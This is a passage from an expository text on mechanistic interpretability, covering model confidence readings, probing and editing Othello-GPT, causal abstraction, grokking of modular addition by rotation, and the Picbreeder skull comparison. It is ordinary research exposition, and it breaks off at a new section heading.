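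To test for a causal effect, the researchers subtracted Gemma 3 27B's average activations on 25 low-confidence questions from those on 25 high-confidence questions, then added or subtracted the difference while the model responded to 500 others. Without this intervention, Gemma declined to answer 28% of the time. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, with 59.2% accuracy on the questions it answered. The strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%, with 53.7% accuracy.

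This is strong evidence that the intervention controlled how often Gemma answered, but weaker evidence that it did so by changing Gemma's confidence in being right. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining, so the difference in activations may partly represent a preference for or against declining. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in probability from declining to answering, but Gemma declines whenever declining is the most probable option, so this nearly restates the result. Using activations from the first round, when Gemma could not decline, would have been a cleaner test.

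All four models also declined more often when the prompt set a higher confidence threshold, but they did not follow the thresholds exactly. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it declined half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. Gemma hardly responded to the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best.

In all four models, stated confidence and the probability of the chosen answer each improved predictions of when the model would decline to answer, even when the other was already known. Stated confidence helped despite being a poor guide to correctness, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the probability.

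Gemma's activations just before it answered held little extra information about correctness. A probe trained to predict correctness from them had an AUROC of 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for the probability of the chosen answer. The part of the probe's signal not explained by the two confidence readings was no better than chance at predicting whether Gemma would decline to answer. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model was acting on its confidence, not on privileged information about whether it was right. The maths probe may have done better because it read activations after a long written solution, whereas Gemma had to answer immediately with a single number.

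### Which reading fits which claim

Weak correlations don't prove that the readings measure different things. Two unreliable thermometers in the same room would often disagree, and using both would still give a better estimate than using one. An intervention that changes one reading but not another is better evidence that they differ. In Gemma, interventions just before a trivia answer did not affect the confidence it later stated, but an intervention at the corresponding point did change whether it declined multiple-choice questions. The comparison is indirect because the tasks and interventions differed, but the results are hard to explain if one internal signal controls both stated confidence and declining.

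"The model's confidence" is therefore best treated as several related quantities. If a company claims that users can rely on the percentages its product displays, it should test them with the product's own prompt, because another format may produce almost unrelated values. Sampling is better suited to checking whether an answer is an arbitrary guess. It was also the most informative reading in the audit by Ghosh and colleagues, though it required about ten times as much computation.

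Researchers can show that a model has information about its errors that it doesn't report only if a probe ranks answers better than both the model's stated confidence and a classifier that sees only the question. They need an intervention to show that the model uses this information.

Sampling is a poor test of whether a system can detect the limits of its understanding. EQUATION, the program with the falling-body formula, always returns the same distance for the same input, so its semantic entropy is 0 even when the object is a feather and the distance is wrong.

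## Decoding internal representations and testing whether they are used

Probes can decode much more than confidence from a network's activations. Chen and colleagues note that researchers often take successful decoding as evidence of a world model. This inference can be wrong because the probe may have learned to compute the property itself, or because the network may contain the information without using it.

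### A probing experiment step by step

The best-studied example is a network called Othello-GPT. In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns which square.

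Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network on 20 million randomly generated games. The training data were lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C5", without rules or pictures of the board. After training, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal about once in 10,000 times. This is the network that scored 0.98 on Vafa and colleagues' compression test.

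A probing experiment on such a network has five steps:

1. Freeze the trained network, so that nothing in it changes.
2. Run it on many games and record the activations at one layer after each move.
3. Work out from the rules whether each square was black, white or empty at that point.
4. Train a probe to predict these labels from the activations.
5. Test the probe on games that it was not trained on.

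A linear probe gives each possible state of each square a score:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*₅₁₂*h*₅₁₂ + *b*

Here *h*₁ to *h*₅₁₂ are the layer's activations, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The probe predicts the state with the highest score. It needs 192 such formulas, one for each of the three states of each of the 64 squares. A non-linear probe adds a calculation between the activations and the scores, so it can detect more complicated patterns.

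Li and colleagues' linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer. Their best non-linear probe got only 1.7% wrong.

### Whether the probe does the work itself

Because the moves determine the board, a powerful enough probe could replay the game and compute the board from any activations that preserved the moves. The activations can't contain more information about the board than the moves do, so a probe can only show that the network has made that information easier to extract.

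Researchers have several ways to check how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own learning rather than from information in the network. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks*, in which the same probe learns random labels. To check a part-of-speech probe, for example, they would assign every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary tag. If the probe got 97% of the real tags right and 92% of the arbitrary ones, its high score on the real tags would be weak evidence that the network represents parts of speech, because the probe could evidently memorise a tag for nearly every word.

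A second check is a surface baseline, a classifier that is given only the input, like the word classifier in Ghosh and colleagues' audit of confidence measures.

Another check is to probe an untrained network, whose activations still depend on the input but reflect no learning. Li and colleagues' non-linear probes got about 26% of squares wrong on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT. That is far better than guessing among three states, probably because it is easy to tell which squares are still empty. The probes got only 1.7% wrong on the trained network, so training must have made the board much easier to decode from the activations.

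### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes had failed because of how the squares were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes on the same network were about 99% accurate in the later layers.

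The choice of labels can determine whether a linear probe succeeds. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black when *m* × *t* is 1. Suppose the activations encode *m* and *t* separately, and a linear probe gives "black" the score *am* + *ct* + *b*. The scores for the two combinations that make the disc black add up to 2*b*, and so do the scores for the two that make it white. So no choice of weights can give both black combinations a higher score than both white ones.

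Othello-GPT has little need to track disc colours, because a move's legality depends on which discs belong to the player making it. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researchers looked for the wrong property.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the finding to seven language models trained on Othello, so the result is not peculiar to one network. The paper reports up to 99% accuracy with a method that doesn't need labelled boards.

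### Editing the board

Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board by changing that representation. Suppose the player about to move has a disc on C4, the opponent has one on D4, and E4 is empty. Playing E4 is legal because it would trap the disc on D4. If D4 belonged to the player instead, E4 would be illegal unless it trapped a disc in another direction. So if the network uses its representation, changing D4 in its activations to the player's disc should make it stop predicting E4 when the change makes that move illegal.

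In 1,000 cases, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until their probe decoded the changed board, then let the network finish its calculation. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on that board, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones as errors. The predictions contained an average of about 2.7 errors without the edit and about 0.1 with it.

In half the cases, no legal game could have produced the edited board. The network's predictions were just as accurate in those cases, which is hard to explain if it had only memorised which moves follow which sequences.

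With a linear probe, researchers can change a disc from "yours" to "mine" simply by adding a multiple of the direction that separates the two states in the probe to the model's activations. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) reports near-perfect results from such edits.

### A board built from local rules

Othello-GPT has too few layers to replay a sixty-move game one move at a time, so it must compute the board state in some other way. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe could decode the board state even from a single-layer network.

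*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report on reverse-engineering the network, found evidence of many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One such rule might mark the disc on D4 as flipped if the last move was E4 and certain nearby squares were occupied. The researchers' best guess was that the network has only such rules, but they could not rule out that it also has a single compact algorithm.

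The editing experiments still show that the network uses its board representation, no matter how it computes it. But whether the network understands Othello depends on what it is supposed to understand. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) takes the target to be the game's dynamics, meaning how each move changes the board and which moves are legal. The probes and edits are strong evidence that Othello-GPT represents the current position, but weaker evidence that it has the general rule for turning discs over, which a person can apply to any line on the board. A network with separate rules for different parts of the board could lack a few of them and still be right nearly all the time.

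### When an internal state counts as a representation

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, bring together four conditions for saying that an internal state represents something:

- *Sensitivity*: the state becomes active when the thing is present in the input, however the input describes it.
- *Specificity*: it reaches its strongest activation only then.
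- *Causal role*: it helps to produce the system's behaviour concerning that thing.
- *Exploitation*: the system uses it in a way that explains why it succeeds at its tasks.

Their main example comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied a sparse autoencoder to the model. This is a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few directions, called *features*, chosen from a very large set. One of the millions of features they found was active when the input concerned the Golden Gate Bridge.

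This feature meets the condition of sensitivity because it responded to many descriptions of the bridge, in several languages, and to photographs. It was also specific, since other bridges and San Francisco landmarks activated it only weakly.

To test whether the Golden Gate Bridge feature affected Claude's output, Templeton and colleagues fixed its activation at ten times the normal maximum. Claude then brought up the bridge in conversations on any subject. When asked about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge.

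Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that Claude uses the feature too. That conclusion needs more support, because the experiment set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, which never happens in ordinary use. The experiment shows that the feature can control what Claude writes, but not that Claude relies on it to answer questions about San Francisco correctly. A better test would be to switch the feature off and see whether Claude gets worse at questions about the bridge but not at others. The evidence for Othello-GPT is stronger, because editing its activations led it to produce the particular moves that were legal on the edited board.

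Many philosophers add that a representation must be capable of being wrong. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) include this among their criteria in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. A smoke detector's alarm can be false because it has a function. Beckmann and Queloz describe a similar argument for language models, in which training gives internal states their functions by selecting them for their effects. On that view, Claude's claim to be a bridge was a misapplication of the feature.

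Researchers can also decode concepts that the text never names. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, one of the prompts Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) gave models asked for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", a model would presumably first identify a black hole. Across five models and 2,400 prompts, the better version of their method ranked the unstated concept among its top ten readings in at least one layer 54.5% of the time. When they replaced one concept's representation with another's, the models' answers shifted towards ones that fitted the new concept.

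One of their examples shows why finding information in a model's activations is different from showing that the model uses it. They gave a model two versions of a puzzle about people's ages, one consistent and one contradictory. The model answered "Noor is the youngest" both times, but for the contradictory version the method decoded "contradiction between the statements" from its activations. If that reading is right, the model represented the contradiction, but this did not change its answer.

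### Matching a network to an algorithm

Editing one square tests a single representation, whereas *causal abstraction* tests whether a whole network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers intervene on the network and check whether the effects are the same as those of matching interventions on the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task from psychology. A child sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the pairs are alike, in the sense that both contain matching pictures or both contain different ones. A natural algorithm has three steps:

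*B*₁ = whether the first two pictures match

*B*₂ = whether the last two pictures match

answer = whether *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the same

Suppose a network receives a circle, a circle, a star and a moon. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the right answer is no. To test whether some part of the network plays the role of *B*₁, researchers run the network on another input whose first two pictures differ, then copy that part's activations into the original run. In the algorithm, changing *B*₁ from "match" to "differ" would make the pairs alike, so the network's answer should change to yes. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

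The general definition has a compact form:

translate(result of intervening on the network) = result of the matching intervention on the algorithm

This has to hold for every intervention under consideration. The translation, or *mapping*, specifies which activations correspond to which steps of the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the equation alone doesn't specify where in the network each step takes place. To locate the steps, researchers also need to assign a separate part of the network to each one.

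Ordinary test results can't replace these interventions. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) examined 50 small image networks, some of which had learned from images in which the amount of ink always agreed with size. An auditor who only watched such networks process ordinary images could not tell whether they used ink or size. Any algorithm the auditor proposed would wrongly predict the results of at least 36% of the interventions for some network that fitted everything the auditor had seen.

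In trained networks, the steps of an algorithm rarely correspond to separate groups of neurons. In earlier work, Geiger and others could not match a trained network to the picture-pair algorithm neuron by neuron, but they succeeded after rotating the activations, or describing them with a different set of axes. A rotation is a linear mapping, like the probes that recovered "mine" and "yours" from Othello-GPT.

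### Why unrestricted mappings match everything

A more complicated mapping can find steps that a system doesn't appear to carry out. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that stores *B*₁ and the final answer but doesn't store *B*₂ separately. *B*₂ can be calculated from the other two, because the second pair matches exactly when *B*₁ and the answer are both yes or both no. A mapping that includes this calculation will therefore find *B*₂ in the circuit.

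Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much more general result. If researchers allow any reversible mapping at each layer, they can match almost any network perfectly to any algorithm for the same task. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
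- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Because every input has its own activations, an unrestricted mapping can identify the input, calculate what the algorithm would do with it, and produce new activations that make the network give that answer. The mapping then computes the algorithm, whatever the network itself does. This is the old objection to powerful probes, and the result shows that adding interventions doesn't remove it.

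The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". They tried to match language models with 31 to 410 million parameters to an algorithm that checks the order of the names. A complex non-linear mapping gave a perfect match even for models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer mapping matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own.

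By the odds formula, a match that researchers could find just as easily in an untrained network is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. Researchers therefore have to decide which mappings are simple enough to count as evidence. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear ones for this task but admit that they can't justify the preference formally. Linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may compute part of the answer. Some networks may also store information non-linearly, and a linear mapping would miss it.

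Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but not the conclusion that causal abstraction is empty. They say a network can implement an algorithm in a minimal sense even if the algorithm explains little about the network. They argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs. For example, a child who really uses the picture-pair algorithm should cope when arrows replace the faces in one pair. They cite work in which steps located with linear mappings helped predict how models would handle new variants of a task, such as prices in a different currency.

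Sutter and colleagues' own results support this reply. A mapping they trained on sentences with one set of names failed on sentences with another set. It had apparently learned how to handle particular names, as a lookup table would, rather than how the model used the order of names in general.

Mappings between a network's internal states and an algorithm seem to me a poor basis for defining understanding but a good source of practical tests. A mapping is good evidence that the network uses the algorithm if it is simple, fails on untrained networks and still works on inputs unlike those used to find it. We can apply these tests without a general theory of which mappings are legitimate.

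### Telling unlikely events from impossible ones

Othello and picture pairs have exact rules, but for everyday events researchers have to rely on human judgments about what could happen. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, found that people distinguish probable events, such as cooling a drink with ice, from improbable ones (with snow), impossible ones (with fire) and inconceivable ones (with "yesterday"). People gave impossible and inconceivable events almost the same near-zero likelihood, so probability alone doesn't explain how they tell the two apart.

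Language models' output probabilities are a poor guide to these categories. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) found that under some conditions every model they tested did worse than chance. The models assigned a higher probability to a brake giving a car a parking ticket than to an explorer giving it one, presumably because brakes are more closely related to cars.

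Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, a study presented in 2026, looked for the categories in models' activations instead. They took pairs of similar sentences from two categories and recorded the activations at the final full stop. For each pair, they subtracted one set of activations from the other, then averaged the differences:

*v* = average of (*h*₁ − *h*₂)

The linear probe classifies a new pair by comparing how far each sentence's activations extend in the direction of *v*. It needs no further fitting once the layer is chosen, so it has little capacity to memorise.

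The directions were found using one set of sentences and tested on three others. In the five models with at least two billion parameters, they matched or beat sentence probability at distinguishing every pair of categories. They also did better than random directions. Accuracy was about 85% even on the hardest distinction, between improbable and impossible events, according to Neuroscience News' *How AI "Brain States" Decode Reality*. The directions also distinguished sentences that contained the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", which a baseline that only counts words cannot do. Results for smaller models were mixed.

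The directions also predicted where people disagree. A simple statistical model based on them gave a 67% chance that people would call staying awake for five days possible, and 53% of people did. For cleaning a cloud, the model gave 9%, and 5% of people called it possible. A similar model based on sentence probability hardly distinguished the two, giving 63% for staying awake and 57% for cleaning a cloud.

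These results meet the sensitivity condition, but specificity is less certain. The direction that separates improbable from impossible events also correlated with how easy a sentence was to imagine, how much sense it made and how grammatical it was.

The evidence that models use the directions is preliminary. Lepori and colleagues added them to two models' activations while the models completed 30 sentences. When they steered Gemma 2 towards the impossible, it wrote about someone measuring furniture with a telescope. The main quantitative result is that the unmodified models assigned lower probability to the new completions, but almost any strong disturbance would have that effect. The researchers compared adding the directions only with adding nothing, not with adding a random direction of the same size.

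Lepori says the work is evidence that models have encoded "something like the causal constraints of the real world". It shows that they separate sentences that violate those constraints from sentences that are merely odd, but a model could do that without representing why fire can't cool a drink. Researchers could test whether a model represents the reason by describing a world where fire is cold and checking whether the activations change accordingly.

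### Comparing sentence meaning in models and brains

Researchers also compare models with the human brain. They can't match its neurons to a model's activations one by one, so they often use *representational similarity analysis*. For every pair of sentences, they measure how similar the brain's two responses are, do the same with the model's activations, and correlate the two lists of similarities. A high correlation means that sentences that produce similar brain responses also tend to produce similar activations in the model.

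In *When word order matters* (2025, revised 2026), Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki scanned the brains of 30 people reading 108 sentences. Sentences on different subjects usually use different words, so even a model that ignores word order can tell them apart. The researchers therefore concentrated on 918 pairs that shared many words. Swapping the two people in one of the sentences, "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director", changes its meaning but keeps the same words.

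They compared the brain data with four kinds of model. One averaged the meanings of the words, and another was a group of five transformers. A graph model recorded the relations between the words, and a hybrid model represented each word's meaning according to its role, such as who did the bringing. They also asked 502 other people to rate how similar the sentences in each pair were.

| Model | Correlation with brain similarities | Correlation with human ratings |
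|---|---|---|
| Average of word meanings | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Hybrid | 0.070 | 0.698 |

The transformers matched the brain better than the word average did but worse than the models built to represent sentence structure. The transformers' representations of sentences with exchanged roles were too similar. Fodor and colleagues conclude that transformers don't combine words and structure into a representation of the whole sentence the way the brain does.

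Transformers may still contain the information. The hybrid model used GPT-4, itself a transformer, to identify the role of each word. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate the sentence pairs directly, its ratings correlated at 0.838 with people's, a higher correlation than for any model in the table. Fodor and colleagues also cite probing studies that found information about word order in transformers. Similarity analysis weighs all of a model's activations together, so information that a probe could easily read may have little effect on the result.

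The brain data are also a doubtful standard of meaning. On these pairs, the correlation between people's ratings and the brain similarities was close to zero, lower than the hybrid model's. If the scans had captured sentence meaning well, the ratings should have matched them better. The scans were noisy, and pairs of long sentences produced similar brain activity whatever they meant, though the main results held after the researchers adjusted for this. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025) adds that this kind of analysis often underestimates meaning that depends on context.

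Researchers who find a close match between a model and the brain would also need to compare it with an untrained network's, because Fodor and colleagues cite studies in which even untrained transformers predicted brain activity well. Similarity to the brain tests whether a model represents sentences in a human way, but GPT-4's ratings suggest that a model can judge what sentences mean much as people do while organising them differently internally.

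## Recovering the algorithm a network has learned

Researchers usually use probes and interventions to test for something they already have in mind, such as a board or a three-step algorithm. A more ambitious approach is to start from a network's *weights*, the numbers adjusted during training, and work out what calculation they perform. One of the most complete results concerns a small transformer that learned to add.

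### A network that generalised late

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used the numbers 0 to 112, which wrap around at 113, so 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 56 comes after 55.

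The network soon answered every training question correctly but did badly on the held-out questions. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its held-out accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

For most of that time the network behaved like a lookup table. *Weight decay*, a penalty that grows with the square of each weight, pushed it to change. Memorising thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than following a rule, so the penalty kept favouring the rule even after the network made no more training errors. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar penalty.

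### Addition by rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that the network places numbers on circles and adds them by rotation. On a 12-hour clock, for example, adding 3 to 10 means starting at 10 and rotating three hours forward to 1.

1. *Turn the numbers into angles.* Each hour is 30°, so 10 becomes *A* = 300° and 3 becomes *B* = 90°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are 0.5 and −0.87 for 10, and 0 and 1 for 3.
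2. *Add the angles.* Two standard identities give the cosine and sine of the total:

   cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B* = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

   sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B* = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

These belong to 30°, the position of 1. Because 390° is the same angle as 30°, the network needs no separate step for subtracting 12.
3. *Score every possible answer.* An answer at angle *C* scores cos(*A* + *B* − *C*), which is highest when *C* matches the total.

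With only one circle, the answers next to the correct one score almost as high. The network solves this by repeating the calculation on circles that turn at different speeds and adding the scores. The table adds a second circle, on which each hour is 150°.

| Possible answer | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
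| 11 or 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 or 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 9 or 5 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| 8 or 6 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| 7 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The second circle increases the right answer's lead from 0.13 to 1.00. With 113 numbers, the slowest circle separates answers even less, because the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network used five faster circles. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

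The network's weights and interventions on its activations both support this account. Of the 56 possible speeds, only six were noticeable in the network's representation of the numbers, and only five of those mattered later. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output. The interventions showed that the network depends almost entirely on the rotations, as measured by the *loss*, a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. When the researchers kept only the parts of the later activations that corresponded to the five circles, the already tiny loss halved. When they removed only those parts, it rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

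Networks other than transformers can also learn this method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network trained on pictures of numbers grokked modular addition and used the same trigonometric identities.

### Progress before the test score moves

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. Their *restricted loss* is the loss when only the five key speeds contribute to the output, so it falls as the rotation method improves. Their *excluded loss* is the loss on the training questions when those speeds are removed. It rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

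| Passes through the training data | Phase | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorisation | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Circuit formation | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Clean-up | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network was building a general method for about 8,000 passes while its held-out loss hardly changed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to interference from the memorised answers, which add noise that obscures the general method's effect until that method is strong enough relative to the noise, when accuracy jumps.

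These measures rely on the five speeds found in the finished network, so the researchers could not have used them to predict when the jump would come. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) proposes two measures based on general patterns in the frequencies, but one tracks progress in addition and the other in multiplication. An investigator would still need to know roughly what kind of algorithm to expect.

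### The clock and the pizza

A perfect score doesn't show which general method a network uses. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of transformer on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary *attention*, the part of a transformer that controls how much each position in the input contributes to the calculation. In the other, every position always contributed equally. Both reached 100% accuracy.

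Zhong and colleagues concluded that the first network used the rotation method, which they called the clock. This method requires multiplying information about the two numbers, which attention makes possible. The second network used a method they called the pizza, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle.

On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies on a line through the centre at 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°, the position of 1. The midpoints for 0 + 1 and 4 + 9 lie on the same line, as do those for every other pair that adds up to 1. The lines for different answers divide the circle into slices, and the network only has to find the right slice. The two methods score an answer differently:

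clock score = cos(*A* + *B* − *C*)

pizza score = |cos((*A* − *B*)/2)| × cos(*A* + *B* − *C*)

The extra factor measures how far the midpoint is from the centre. It is 0.97 for 0 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3. For 1 + 7 it is 0, because the numbers are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre, which belongs to every slice. A pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that numbers opposite on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at certain distances between the two numbers, as the formula predicts. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's output, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

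Many networks matched neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that answered every held-out question correctly met the researchers' strict criterion for arranging the numbers in circles.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) questions whether the clock and the pizza are really different. It examines the clock network that Zhong and colleagues released. If attention had already added the angles, the next layer should have received points on the edge of a circle. Instead the points filled a disc, as they do in a pizza network. Across hundreds of trained networks, the two designs were almost indistinguishable by this kind of test. The paper concludes that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

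*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that all these networks follow a single, more abstract procedure. Each circle narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and only the right answer belongs to every group. The Chinese remainder theorem works in a similar way. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. On this view, the clock and the pizza are like two programs that implement the same search with different data structures.

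Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends partly on how much detail the description includes. The description is also easy to get wrong. McCracken and colleagues report that *A Toy Model of Universality* extended the rotation method to networks that combine rearrangements of a list, but that other researchers found a different mechanism in networks trained under identical conditions. For judging understanding, this dispute matters less than the difference between any of these methods and a table, because all of the methods work for pairs the network has never seen.

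### How language models add

In ordinary addition, the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so it can be found by adding them on a clock with ten positions, where the count returns to 0 after 9. Beckmann and Queloz cite several studies in which language models appear to add this way, combining remainders such as this last digit with rough estimates of the sum's size.

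When Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the sum at around 92, a second computes that it ends in 5, and a third computes that it ends in 95. The model combines these results and answers 95. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) cites this case as evidence that models add with a collection of heuristics instead of one proper algorithm. It also cites research that found rules that apply only when a number is within a certain range.

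The evidence for rotation and the evidence for heuristics conflict less than they seem to. On a circle with ten positions, 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. Adding the angles gives 540°, which is the same as 180°, the position of 5. The rule for the last digit could therefore be a rotation. Combining this rule with an estimate is also a valid method, since 95 is the only number ending in 5 that is within 5 of 92. A model that always estimated the sum that closely and always got the last digit right would always get the sum right.

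Researchers would learn more by asking how many cases each mechanism covers. Disabling part of a single general circuit should reduce accuracy on sums of every size, while disabling one rule from a large collection should affect only the cases that rule handles. Researchers would also need to know how much each mechanism contributes to the output. In the modular network, five rotations accounted for 95% of the variation in the output, but the 36 + 59 example includes no such figure for Claude.

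Kumar and colleagues give a behavioural example from GPT-3. In all three attempts, it correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but it answered 10 each time for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. They call this clear evidence that it used different algorithms for different objects, but a model with one addition circuit could fail in the same way if it had trouble extracting the numbers from sentences about animals. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, though, as they point out, this doesn't show that its internal methods had become unified.

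### Compact and reusable structure

The rotation method is shorter than a table, which is one reason to prefer it. An answer between 0 and 112 takes about 6.8 bits to store, so storing the answers to the network's 3,831 training questions would take about 26,000 bits. In a common programming language, the expression (a+b)%113 gives the answer to every question and is nine characters, or 72 bits, long. Beckmann and Queloz note that a network's complexity, measured by its description length or something similar, typically falls when it groks.

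A short rule can still be wrong, so a fair comparison also counts the cost of its mistakes:

total description length = bits to state the rule + bits to correct its errors on the data

Even this total depends on which data it covers. The shortcut that BERT seemed to use, predicting "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first, has a very short description. It was also right for most of the relevant training examples, so correcting its errors there would have added little to the total. Compactness favours general rules over tables, but it doesn't guarantee that the general rule is the right one.

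Good structure should also be reusable, with one mechanism handling every case it applies to. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment by Merullo and colleagues that separated weights that many inputs depend on from weights that only a few depend on. Removing the weights that few inputs depend on made language models worse at reciting memorised text and at answering factual questions from memory. The models mostly kept their ability to reason logically and to answer questions from a supplied text. They therefore contained both shared mechanisms and a large store of special cases.

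### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues argue that good structure also keeps independent factors separate, so that one can change without affecting the others. They compared two networks that each draw a single picture by taking the position of a pixel and returning its colour. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every possible input. The researchers can also display the activations of each *neuron*, a single unit of the network, as a picture.

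The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A visitor saw 15 pictures, chose one or more as parents, and received a new set made by slightly altered copies of the parents' networks. Over many generations, one line of pictures developed into a skull. Kumar and colleagues made the second network by keeping the first one's layout, replacing its weights with random ones, and using standard training to reproduce the skull. The two networks' pictures look identical.

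In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's final picture is symmetric, but none of its 12 internal layers shows any symmetry. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network draws the two sides of the skull separately, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect one another.

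The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight opened the mouth and changing another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing any weight distorted the picture in ways that made no visual sense. They chose the published examples to show both networks at their best, but they also released the full set.

The two networks give the same answer to every possible question, so no test of their outputs could tell them apart. On a model-based account, the Picbreeder network has a much better claim to understand that the skull is symmetrical. A defender of an ability-based account could reply that the networks differ in what they could learn next. Kumar and colleagues make a similar argument, on the grounds that learning consists of changing weights. The single-weight changes are indirect evidence of this difference. A more direct test would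 be to train both networks to draw the skull with its mouth open and see which learned faster.

### How far the skull result generalises

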